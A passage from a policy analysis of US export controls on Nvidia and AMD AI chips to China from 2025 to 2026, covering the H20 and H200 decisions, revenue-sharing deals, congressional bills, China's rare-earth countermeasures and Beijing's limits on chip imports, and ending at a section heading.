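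On 10 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House. Four days later Nvidia said it was applying to sell the H20 in China again and that the government had assured it of licences. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," according to The Japan Times. Bessent now called the H20 control "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London".

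Lutnick gave other reasons. He told Bloomberg TV on 23 July that the H20 was now Nvidia's fourth-best chip and was comparable to Huawei's best, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He had also said that Washington wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's U-Turn on Nvidia Spurs Talk of Grand Bargain With China* (2025) contrasts this goal with the Biden administration's aim of keeping "as large a lead as possible". In August Bessent added that he did not want Huawei to set the standard for AI in other countries.

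The last three reasons hardly explain the timing, because Nvidia was already selling better chips than the H20 in April and Huawei was already a competitor. They may explain why officials thought they were conceding little. But they are hard to reconcile with a trade for magnets, because if selling H20s to China is good for the United States, it is odd to ask Beijing for something in return.

The trade explanation is stronger, because trade relations did change between April and July. Two cabinet secretaries gave it, including Bessent, even though it contradicted what he had told Congress a month earlier. But saying that a control was a bargaining chip all along could also be a way to make a retreat look planned. Nobody had publicly connected the H20 with the London deal in June, and the announcement came within days of Huang's visit. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy,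 said Nvidia had gone from being the main target of US technology controls to being the main influence on them.

The most likely explanation is that the truce made a concession possible and Huang's lobbying helped determine which one. The evidence for the truce's role is stronger than the evidence for Huang's. If this explanation is right, the H20 reversal showed that Washington would trade computing power for something it urgently needed, but not that it had any new interest in limiting AI.

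### Fifteen percent

On 11 August 2025, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips in China in exchange for export licences. He also suggested that he might allow sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Bessent called the deal a "beta test" that the government could extend to other industries.

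The money did not cause the reversal, since the assurance of licences came about four weeks before the 15 percent share. Ray Wang, a semiconductor analyst whom Gordon interviewed, regarded the share as an add-on to a decision that came out of the trade talks. The small amount of money involved fits this view. On Nvidia's forecast of $15 billion in lost sales, 15 percent would bring in $2.25 billion, which the federal government spends in about three hours.

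Both leaders of the House committee on China objected to the deal. John Moolenaar, its Republican chairman, warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its top Democrat, said the deal would show China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

Moolenaar's worry is that a government that earns money from licences has a reason to approve more of them, whatever the state of relations with China. Krishnamoorthi worries that buyers may learn to treat each new control as a starting point for bargaining. Either problem would make later changes harder to interpret. The committee's Democrats had made a similar complaint in July, before the 15 percent existed. In a letter to Lutnick, they quoted his remark about magnets and warned that bargaining over the H20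 would erode the credibility of export controls (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025).

There was also a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Derek Scissors, an analyst of the Chinese economy, told Fortune (2025) that taxing exports only when Washington relaxes a control would trade security for revenue, which he compared to cutting the defence budget.

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, predicted to Gordon that Congress, the press and the bureaucracy would push back, and that this would discourage further weakening of the controls. They did push back, but only after a much larger loosening.

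### The H200 and its nine certifications

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China and that the government would take 25 percent. By TPP, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20. Rhodium had asked that summer whether the H20 reversal was a one-off transaction or the start of a lasting change in policy, and the H200 decision settled the question.

The theory behind the policy came from David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis by a former State Department lawyer, summarises his view that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips, which gives Washington leverage, than for China to build its own. This argument about markets and dependence would favour selling chips even if American and Chinese officials never discussed AI.

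The rule that BIS published on 15 January 2026 is better evidence than the announcement, because it lists what Washington wanted from exporters. BIS names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that fall within its limits on TPP and memory bandwidth. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of roughly 20,900. The TPP limit of 21,000 is less than half a percent above that of the MI325X, the more powerful of the two chips. BIS seems to have set the limit to fit products that two American companies already had for sale, which suggests a commercial purpose. This is only a hint, though, because BIS also seems to have had a particular chip in mind when it set the limit in 2022, and it was tightening controls then.

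An exporter has to make nine certifications. They fall into these groups:

- *American supply.* Besides the promises about American orders and the 50 percent cap, the exporter reports how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers and certifies that sales to China will not divert factory capacity from them.
- *Customers in China.* The chips may not go to military or weapons users, who may not use them remotely either. The exporter describes the buyer's security and its procedures for screening customers, and lists any remote users from China and seven other places. Cloud companies that rent out the chips accept limits on passing on the models trained on them.
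- *Testing.* An independent American laboratory checks a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims.

In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Congress dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Khawam. A few weeks later BIS adopted the supply conditions, a version of the same idea, in a rule that the administration could change at any time.

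The nine certifications don't include the 25 percent, but the rule makes it easier to collect. Case-by-case review applies only to chips exported *from the United States*, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else. Factories in Taiwan make the chips, so Nvidia has to bring them into the United States before sending them on, and the government can charge a tariff when they arrive. The testing requirement provides a security reason for this route. Officials may have designed the rule around the tariff or merely noticed that the two fitted together. Either way, the government can collect the money through a tariff on imports, which avoids at least the obvious form of the objection to taxing exports.

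Critics doubted that the security conditions would work. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS found that compliance would be hard to verify, because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, another think tank, concluded that no enforceable policy could permit such sales and protect security. The volume cap was also generous. By Khawam's figures, it would have allowed nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026.

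Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" the terms. The terms are detailed enough to suggest that security officials had a real part in writing them, even if someone else made the decision to sell. So the record should list revenue and industrial strategy as the main reasons for the decision, and security as the reason for the restrictions on customers.

The US government granted licences in May 2026, the month Trump visited Beijing, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter, according to Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress. Beijing's reluctance to let Chinese companies buy the chips was a large part of the reason.

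### Whether Washington asked for an AI safety commitment

No public evidence shows that Washington asked for a commitment on AI safety in exchange for allowing exports of the H20 or the H200. For the H20, officials cited rare-earth magnets, and then a share of revenue, as what the US would get in return. For the H200, they wanted a tariff and the nine certifications.

Such a commitment would most naturally appear in the certifications, but they contain none. A buyer does not have to limit the size of its training runs, test its models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. The laboratory tests concern chips, not AI models. All the duties fall on companies, and the Chinese government promises nothing. The closest condition restricts who may hold a model, but not how dangerous the model may be. Unless BIS agrees, cloud providers may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips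 to users whom the exporter has not disclosed.

Officials probably didn't raise AI safety privately. When Lutnick and Bessent were attacked for trading away a security control, they defended themselves by pointing to the magnets they had got in return. A Chinese promise about AI would have been a better defence, but neither man mentioned one.

In 2025 and early 2026, Washington used concessions on chip exports to obtain magnets and money, which suggests that limits on AI were a low priority for it at the time. This is only modest evidence, because a magnet shortage can stop a car factory within weeks and nothing about AI safety was as urgent. But the H20 and H200 decisions were commercial transactions, so they were not a reason to think an AI agreement had become more likely.

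### Congress as a separate actor

Referring to the US government as "Washington" is misleading because its branches disagree. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce. Congress has delegated much of that power to the president through export-control laws, and it can take some of it back.

Within two weeks of the H200 announcement in December 2025, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists Moolenaar among the original cosponsors, and Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) presents the bill as a response to the H200 decision. The committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026, six days after the BIS rule took effect. The executive branch was therefore loosening the controls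 in the same month that a House committee voted to tighten them, so anyone using the controls to judge the prospects for an agreement needs to track the executive branch and Congress separately.

The administration disliked the bill. When a social media post called the bill an attack on presidential authority, Sacks reposted the message with the comment "Correct". About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days, in such similar language that two of them made the same typing error. Nobody has established who organised this, but an apparent wave of opinion about chip policy can come from one office.

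Members of Congress support tighter controls for different reasons. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December 2026, its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence. In her opening statement, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, called for reining in "unlimited development" of AI. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that both want to keep advanced chips from China. Scott's argument makes it harder to imagine the United States accepting limits on its own AI, but Warren's does not, so a vote for chip controls is not necessarily a vote against an AI agreement.

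Party politics determines some of the timing. Senate Democrats held a news conference in September 2026, while Xi was visiting Washington, to demand votes on the chip bills. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". The Democrats had first made the demand several months earlier, but the visit gave them an audience.

### Three bills in the defence bill

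By the summer of 2026 three bills were travelling together.

The **AI Overwatch Act** would treat advanced chips much like weapons. In the version that the House committee approved in January, the Commerce Department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before licensing chips such as the H200 for China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. The department would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, including Blackwell. It would also have to refuse them for any chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 that was as powerful as the H200's class, so Nvidia could not design a new chip to fit just under the higher limit, as it designed the H20 to fit under an earlier one. The January version would also have cancelled existing licences.

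Blocking a sale under the 30-day procedure would be difficult because the president can veto the resolution. Khawam notes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales over 50 years and have never stopped a sale that way. The procedure mostly serves to make officials explain their decisions in advance. The automatic refusal is a stronger constraint. The committee set it at two years or more, but by July negotiators had shortened it to 18 months, according to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news item that the office republished.

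The **Chip Security Act**, introduced in the Senate by Republican Tom Cotton, would require a way to track the location of advanced chips. Exporters would have to tell the government if a chip was diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March 2026.

Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the **MATCH Act** with Schumer and two other senators. The bill would press countries such as the Netherlands and Japan to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, and would apply US controls to their companies if they did not. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML. Industry groups lobbied against all three bills, though the AI company Anthropic did not join them. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that the Chinese government had also objected.

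In July, supporters added the chip bills to a large package of Senate amendments to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets military policy. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so a measure inside it can become law without a separate vote. The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, as MeriTalk reported. The Senate's bill stalled because Democrats opposed the war with Iran and the cost of the package. If the chip measures become law at the end of the year, the timing will reflect the dispute over Iran more than any development between the US and China.

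In the autumn, news outlets reported that Huang had had a relationship with a woman whom US officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. Lawmakers and campaigners told Reuters that this made legislation more likely (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access To AI Chips*, 2026). At the December hearing, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but maintained that the company had obeyed the law. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

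Scott had not backed the bills before. He endorsed them on the day of the hearing, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) noted, and his was the last approval that the negotiators needed. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass Defence Bill*, relays Bloomberg's reporting on the compromise:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months and keep the 30-day review for other advanced chips. It now also covers remote access to chips in data centres abroad.
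- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring.
- The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to align their controls. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, where earlier wording would have banned it.

None of this was law on 4 December 2026. The negotiators had yet to release the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it before it could go to Trump. The GAIN AI Act came close to passing in 2025 but was left out of the final bill. These measures will probably not be dropped in the same way, because congressional leaders have agreed to include them and Nvidia's influence in Congress is much weaker. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

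If Trump signs the defence bill, his signature will be poor evidence of his views on China, because he can't reject the chip measures without rejecting the whole bill. He did veto the fiscal 2021 bill, for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him.

### What a president can trade away

The president can undo most BIS rules quickly and alone. The government imposed its control on the H20 by notifying one company, and gave it up by assuring that company of licences. Trump can therefore offer Xi a rule change at a summit and deliver it within weeks.

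A statute stays in force until Congress changes it or it expires. The closest precedent is from 1998, when Congress worried that American satellite companies were helping China. In the defence act for fiscal 1999, it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control over them from the Commerce Department to the State Department. Congress did not let the president reverse this until the defence act for fiscal 2013, which still barred satellite exports to China.

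If the AI Overwatch Act passes, Trump will not be able to offer Xi Blackwell chips while the bar lasts, so the lack of such an offer at later summits would not be a sign of coldness. He will still have a good deal to trade, because the 30-day procedure leaves decisions about the H200 largely with him, and he keeps control of tariffs, most Entity List decisions and how vigorously the controls are enforced. He can also tighten controls beyond what the statute requires, so tightening by BIS would still reveal something about his intentions.

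A statute can strengthen the American position in a negotiation as well as weaken it. The other side gives less weight to a concession that a president can easily make, because he can also easily take it back. Nvidia's Chinese customers lost the H20 in April 2025 and were promised it again in July, with no assurance that the promise would last. If a president could persuade Congress to change the law, Beijing would value that more than a change in a rule. A statute also helps a president who wants to refuse a request. With one in place, Trump could truthfully tell Xi that he could not approve Blackwell sales himself, and ask for something else.

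A BIS rule shows what the president's officials wanted that month, once an observer has worked out the motive, while a statute shows what a large part of Congress has wanted for a year or more. Congress's views matter little for forecasting talks or shared statements, which a president can arrange without it, but they matter more for forecasting checkable limits. A treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and even an informal agreement would be fragile if Congress were hostile to it. A vote to withhold chips shows that many senators don't trust the president to bargain with China over AI, though it doesn't show how they would vote on mutual limits.

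The bar on Blackwell also ends on a date that negotiators can plan around. If Trump signs the bill in December 2026, the bar will expire 18 months later, in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends. He could not promise Xi the chips before then, but he could promise not to ask Congress for an extension.

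## Reading China's countermeasures and buying decisions

Lutnick and Bessent justified resuming H20 sales to China by pointing to the magnets Washington got in return. That was a good trade only if a magnet shortage hurts the United States as badly as a chip shortage hurts China, or hurts it sooner. A magnet shortage does hurt sooner, and Beijing has used this as leverage since April 2025. The best public evidence of what Beijing wants is the timing of its restrictions on metals, what it accepts in exchange for easing them, and which American chips it allows in.

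### Where the leverage comes from

The rare earths are 17 metals, most of them fairly common in the ground. Separating them from one another is hard because it takes many rounds of chemical treatment and leaves a lot of toxic waste. China built separation plants over several decades while other countries mostly let theirs close, so its share is larger in refining and magnet production than in mining. According to the International Energy Agency, China accounted for about 60 percent of mining, 91 percent of refining and 94 percent of permanent-magnet production in 2024 for the rare earths used in magnets. A new mine in Australia does little to reduce dependence on China if its ore still has to be refined there.

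Manufacturers need only small amounts of these metals but have few good substitutes. Dysprosium keeps the magnets in lithography machines strong at high temperatures, and yttrium compounds line the chambers in which plasma etches circuits into silicon, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. Beijing controls some other metals in the same way, including gallium and germanium. These two are used in radar, power electronics, fibre optics and infrared imaging, according to International Business Times' *China Gives US Chipmakers Two-Month Lifeline* (2026).

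Cutting off magnets does damage faster than cutting off chips. A car factory that runs out of magnets has to stop production, while a Chinese AI company that can't buy new chips can keep using its old ones and falls behind over years. Beijing therefore has more leverage in a standoff of a month or two, which helps to explain why Washington made concessions so quickly in the summer of 2025.

Since April 2025, exporters of seven rare earths and magnets made from them have needed a licence from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). An exporter tells the ministry who the customer is and what the material is for, and the ministry has 45 working days to decide. According to Pillsbury's table of the Chinese controls, the requirement names no country, so Beijing can put pressure on one country by slowing approvals for shipments there and still deny that it has an embargo. It can also ease the pressure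 without changing any rule, by issuing a general licence that covers repeated shipments. Electronic products containing the magnets need no licence, which gives foreign companies a reason to do more of their manufacturing in China.

### Answers to tariffs and answers to chip controls

Beijing had few ways to respond when the first chip controls came in October 2022, and its main formal response was a complaint to the World Trade Organization. In July 2023, it announced that exporters would need licences for gallium and germanium. This came days after the Netherlands had published its own limits on chipmaking tools and while Washington was preparing a second round of controls. China announced similar licensing for graphite in October, three days after BIS released that second round. Chinese officials did not call either step retaliation, and the case for seeing them as retaliation rests on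 the dates and the choice of materials.

China's countermeasures in December 2024 are less ambiguous. One day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to its Entity List, MOFCOM issued a notice aimed only at the United States. The first clause bans exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to American military users. Under the second, China will "in principle" not permit sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to any American buyer, which amounts to a presumption of denial. The second clause also requires stricter checks on graphite.

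China's most damaging measures of 2025 responded to tariffs. In February, as a new American tariff took effect, Beijing required licences for tungsten and four other metals. On 4 April, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, it added seven rare earths. Washington did not tell Nvidia about the H20 licence requirement until 9 April, so the rare-earth controls can't have been a response to it. Counting them as a response to chip controls would overstate how strongly Beijing retaliates over chips.

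| Date | What came before | What Beijing did | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dutch limits on chipmaking tools; second US round in preparation | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Memory and tool controls, 140 Entity List additions | US-only ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials; ban on sales to the US military | First ban suspended to 27 January 2027; military ban in force |
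| February 2025 | Tariff | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | In force |
| April 2025 | Tariffs on most countries | Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets | In force, with general licences promised |
| October 2025 | Affiliates Rule, Entity List additions, port fees | Six control notices, including one on foreign-made goods | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |

### Geneva, London and Madrid

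On 12 May 2025 negotiators in Geneva agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China agreed to suspend the countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. The next day the Commerce Department issued its guidance against Huawei's Ascend chips. China's magnet exports remained slow because Beijing kept the licensing system and processed applications at its own pace. By the end of the month Washington had restricted chip-design software and Trump was saying China had "totally violated" the agreement.

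Each government could point to a breach by the other. Geopolitechs cites press reports that the Ascend guidance set off the escalation, but says they are unverified. The two governments settled the dispute at the June talks in London, where China agreed to grant magnet licences in exchange for the removal of some American controls, including the one on software.

The same thing happened in the autumn. Negotiators met in Madrid on 14 and 15 September, and both sides reported progress. Bessent reportedly said that Washington would not lift existing technology restrictions but would add no new ones, which he called "the promise of things that won't happen". Two weeks later BIS issued a new restriction, the Affiliates Rule.

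Before this rule, BIS's restrictions on a listed company did not automatically apply to the companies it owned, so a listed company could keep buying through an unlisted subsidiary. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule extends the same restrictions to a firm if listed companies together own at least half of it. For example, a firm owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another would count as listed.

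BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save only 245 licence applications, but that figure probably understates the rule's effect. A seller who expects a refusal drops the customer without applying. Sellers also have to find out who owns every Chinese buyer, and some would rather not sell at all.

MOFCOM condemned the rule about an hour after it came out. Hu Xijin, a hawkish Chinese commentator, traced the whole autumn crisis to it, and Geopolitechs agrees that it enraged the Chinese government. But Washington had also added dozens of companies to the Entity List just before or since the Madrid talks, announced fees on Chinese ships, and sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil. Export controls were the main provocation for what came next, ahead of the shipping fees and oil sanctions.

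### The October 2025 controls

On 9 October, the first working day after a national holiday, MOFCOM issued six notices on rare earths, battery materials and superhard materials. It also blacklisted 14 foreign organisations. Most were defence companies, but one was TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart. TechInsights had found parts from TSMC and Samsung in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

The most ambitious notice copied the American foreign direct product rules. Under MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a foreign company would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, or parts containing them, if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. For example, a Japanese firm that made a $2,000 magnet assembly containing $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium could not sell it to a German customer without a Chinese licence. American rules of this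 type usually start at 10 or 25 percent of an item's value, though BIS applies no minimum to some advanced goods.

The notice also had its own 50 percent ownership clause. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the ministry's spokesperson said the clause was needed to stop evasion, a justification similar to Washington's for such rules. In CLS Fintech's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025), the ministry described the controls as limited in scope and promised to make licensing easier. This reassured few people, and a source quoted by Geopolitechs said ASML was already preparing for disruption.

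Two clauses concern AI. Beijing would judge applications case by case if the goods were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers. It would do the same if they were for research on "artificial intelligence (AI) with potential military uses". The notice does not define that phrase, which could easily cover a general-purpose language model. MOFCOM would therefore have had discretion over parts for most leading chip factories and AI laboratories outside China.

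The military clause is poor evidence that China is interested in AI limits. It does not restrict Chinese developers or require any promise about AI from foreign governments, and its structure comes from American export law. It does show that Beijing had identified where restricting rare earths could slow American AI.

### What the truce suspends

Trump replied to the October notices by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff from 1 November. Negotiators worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi settled them in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Beijing suspended its six notices for a year and the December 2024 ban on gallium and similar materials until 27 November 2026.

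China suspended its six notices on 7 November 2025, before most of them had taken effect, so it had relatively little to undo. Four were due to start the next day, and the rule on foreign-made goods would have started on 1 December. The Affiliates Rule, by contrast, had been in force for six weeks. Most of the October package served only as a threat, though a very effective one.

China kept its older licensing requirements but promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite going to American users and their suppliers. Pillsbury's table still lists the April 2025 rare-earth requirement as valid, so American buyers received permission that the ministry can withdraw without publishing a new rule. National Law Review therefore overstates the deal when it says that the promise in effect removes controls dating from 2023. Beijing also never suspended its ban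 on sales to American military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) points out.

Bessent announced the extension on 23 September 2026, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng. *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes Bessent as wanting "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". Bessent also said that China was keeping its promise to buy soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The legal texts followed on 9 November, when the Federal Register published BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). MOFCOM announced its own extension the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

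Parts of the truce end on different days. The Affiliates Rule and the October notices are suspended until 10 January 2027, but the gallium ban is suspended until 27 January, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The default matters more than the exact date, because BIS wrote the original suspension so that the Affiliates Rule would return automatically, and the extension only moves the date. If negotiators miss the deadline by a week because of a holiday or a dispute over soybeans, the controls will tighten without anyone having decided to tighten them. Observers should wait to see whether either side enforces the returning rules before treating their return as news about AI.

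### Restraint without much trust

Over these three years, each government may have learned that the other can hurt it, so both threaten and bargain but stop short of the most harmful measures. Alternatively, each round of threats may be making the next promise harder to believe.

The swaps support the first reading. The two sides traded magnets for software in London and exchanged suspensions in Busan, then renewed those suspensions on the same day with the same end date. Beijing has also let some provocations pass. It announced no new mineral controls over the H20 requirement itself, and it extended the gallium suspension five days after the American remote-access rule took effect. Chinese experts quoted by Global Times called that extension a gesture of goodwill. State media would be expected to say so, but the extension did allow exports of the metals to continue.

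The first evidence for the second reading is timing. The Ascend guidance came one day after the Geneva talks, and the Affiliates Rule came two weeks after the Madrid talks. Chinese observers call these "small moves" and explain them in two ways. Hu thought Washington was creating leverage for the next round, while Geopolitechs wondered whether American agencies were failing to coordinate. The second explanation reflects better on Bessent but is hardly better for an AI agreement, because Beijing would have to doubt whether an American negotiator could get the rest of the government to keep a promise. The complaint continued after the truce. In November 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) cited Chinese experts urging Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage.

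Americans have their own grievance, because the magnets they thought they had secured in Geneva did not come. China's export controls have also expanded, from licensing two metals in 2023 to claiming authority over Japanese magnets in 2025. The first suspension lasted a year and the second two months. The truce has not stopped China from building up its controls. In October 2026 it added 40 products, some of them in AI, to a list of goods that exporters must register before shipping, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

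The evidence fits restraint better than trust, and governments can show restraint without trusting each other. A magnet deal needs very little trust, because American factories would know within weeks if the magnets didn't arrive, and Washington could restore its controls the same day. A limit on AI training would need more, because one side could break it for months before the other noticed, and might gain a lead that no later retaliation could reverse. The truce is therefore a fair reason to expect that the two governments can hold talks and perhaps run an incident channel, but it is much weaker evidence that they could agree on limits each side can check. The sample is also tiny, with only three breakdowns and three repairs, all under one American president.

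### The chips China would not take

When the US loosens its export controls, companies may sell chips to China, but the Chinese government must also accept them, and since the summer of 2025 it has repeatedly refused to do so.

Within weeks of Washington's assurance that it would license sales of Nvidia's H20, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying the chip. They cited security concerns about possible backdoors, and Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" had made matters worse. That autumn, customs officers began strict inspections at major ports to make sure that companies stopped ordering the chips Nvidia designs for China, according to a Financial Times report cited by Geopolitechs. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. It had earlier estimated that losing this market would cost it $15 billion.

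The H200 is a much better chip, and its reception has been more complicated. In May 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 each. None had arrived by late May. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported more licensed buyers but still hardly any deliveries.

The first sizeable batches of H200 chips arrived in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to a Financial Times report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). By then the US reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000. Beijing wanted companies to keep the rest outside the mainland and let them ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so chips sent there count as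 exports to China even though Beijing has kept them off the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* notes that the city can't power them.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people quoted in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter to 25 October.

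These figures are hard to reconcile. At close to normal prices, $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion or more. Sales in the previous quarter were too small to explain the difference. Nvidia or its distributors may still own much of the stock, or the two sources may have been wrong about its size. The number that entered the mainland is better supported, since separate reports in August and November both describe batches of about 10,000. If those reports are right, Beijing has probably let in less than a tenth of what Washington would allow.

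### Why Beijing says no

The Chinese government is refusing chips that Chinese companies want, holding back its own AI companies to protect its chipmakers. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no special permission from Washington, worth over $35 billion at list price.

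The pattern of China's approvals fits industrial policy best. In July The Information reported that officials would let companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in all for training models, but wanted them to put Chinese processors first for running finished models. Beijing may also be feigning indifference to get a better offer, or it may fear sabotage or another reversal like that of April 2025, when Washington cut off H20 sales overnight. Each of these motives probably plays some part.

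That division matches what Chinese factories can make. Huawei and its competitors have no equal to the H200 for training, so Beijing lets in enough to keep the leading laboratories going. The H20's strength was running models, which Chinese chips can already do, so it competed with Huawei and offered little that China lacked. Fear of backdoors is unlikely to be Beijing's main motive, because it lets its best laboratories use the suspect chips. Holding out for a better price doesn't explain the policy alone either, since it would give Beijing no reason to distinguish between training and running.

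If Beijing lets in 3 million of the graphics cards on order, its commitment to home-made chips is weaker than its treatment of the H200 implies. But orders don't always lead to deliveries, as the H200 has shown.

### What a declined loosening reveals

When China turns down chips that Washington has offered, the offer still shows that American officials were willing to sell, whatever their mix of financial and strategic motives. But it gives Chinese developers little computing power and resolves none of Beijing's grievances. The record of chip controls therefore needs another column for what Chinese regulators allow. The January 2026 entry would read "looser, medium" for American law and "mostly blocked, small batches from August" for Chinese practice.

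The refusal also weakens the case for a popular idea, that Washington could trade chips for Chinese commitments on AI. When Washington offered the H200, it asked for no such commitment, only a tariff and paperwork that fell on the companies, and Beijing still turned most of the chips away. If Beijing declines chips when it has to make no political concession, it is unlikely to accept limits on its AI development to get them.

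China's bargains suggest that it values help in making things for itself more than finished chips. In London, Beijing released magnets and regained access to chip-design software, which Chinese engineers use to design their own processors. In Busan, Beijing suspended its October controls and Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, which let Chinese firms keep buying American parts and tools through their subsidiaries. Lutnick said that the H20 was also part of the magnet deal, but Beijing's later treatment of the chip suggests that it had never wanted it very much. If Washington offered to relax export controls in return for a promise about AI, relief on chipmaking tools, memory or the Entity List would probably tempt Beijing more than finished chips. That relief would also be riskier for Washington, because China would keep the benefit if the promise failed.

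There is no public sign that either government has proposed such an exchange. Bessent handled both the truce and the planned AI dialogue in September 2026, so linking them would have been easy, but the two sides announced them as separate matters.

A change in Beijing's buying policy would deserve more attention than another American licence. If regulators released the stock of chips in Hong Kong while AI talks were making progress, that would suggest Beijing was newly willing to depend on American supply. But it might only mean that Huawei had missed its production targets, so an observer would want to check Chinese chip output first.

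It is still unclear what Beijing would do if Washington offered Blackwell chips. Servers with these chips sell for more than 20 million yuan on China's unofficial market, over three times the price of an H200 server, and Chinese factories make nothing comparable. Trump has hinted at selling a weakened version but has never allowed sales, so Beijing has not yet had to decide whether to accept them.

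## Checking control changes against the record of AI talks

If changes in chip controls reliably indicated the prospects for an agreement, AI talks would tend to follow loosenings and stall after tightenings. Between October 2022 and early December 2026, the US and China reached six milestones on AI, and Washington made a dozen medium or large changes to what Chinese users could get. No milestone came within 60 days of a loosening, and four came within 60 days of a tightening. The presidents' travel schedule accounts for most of this pattern, so it doesn't show that tightening helps.

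### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

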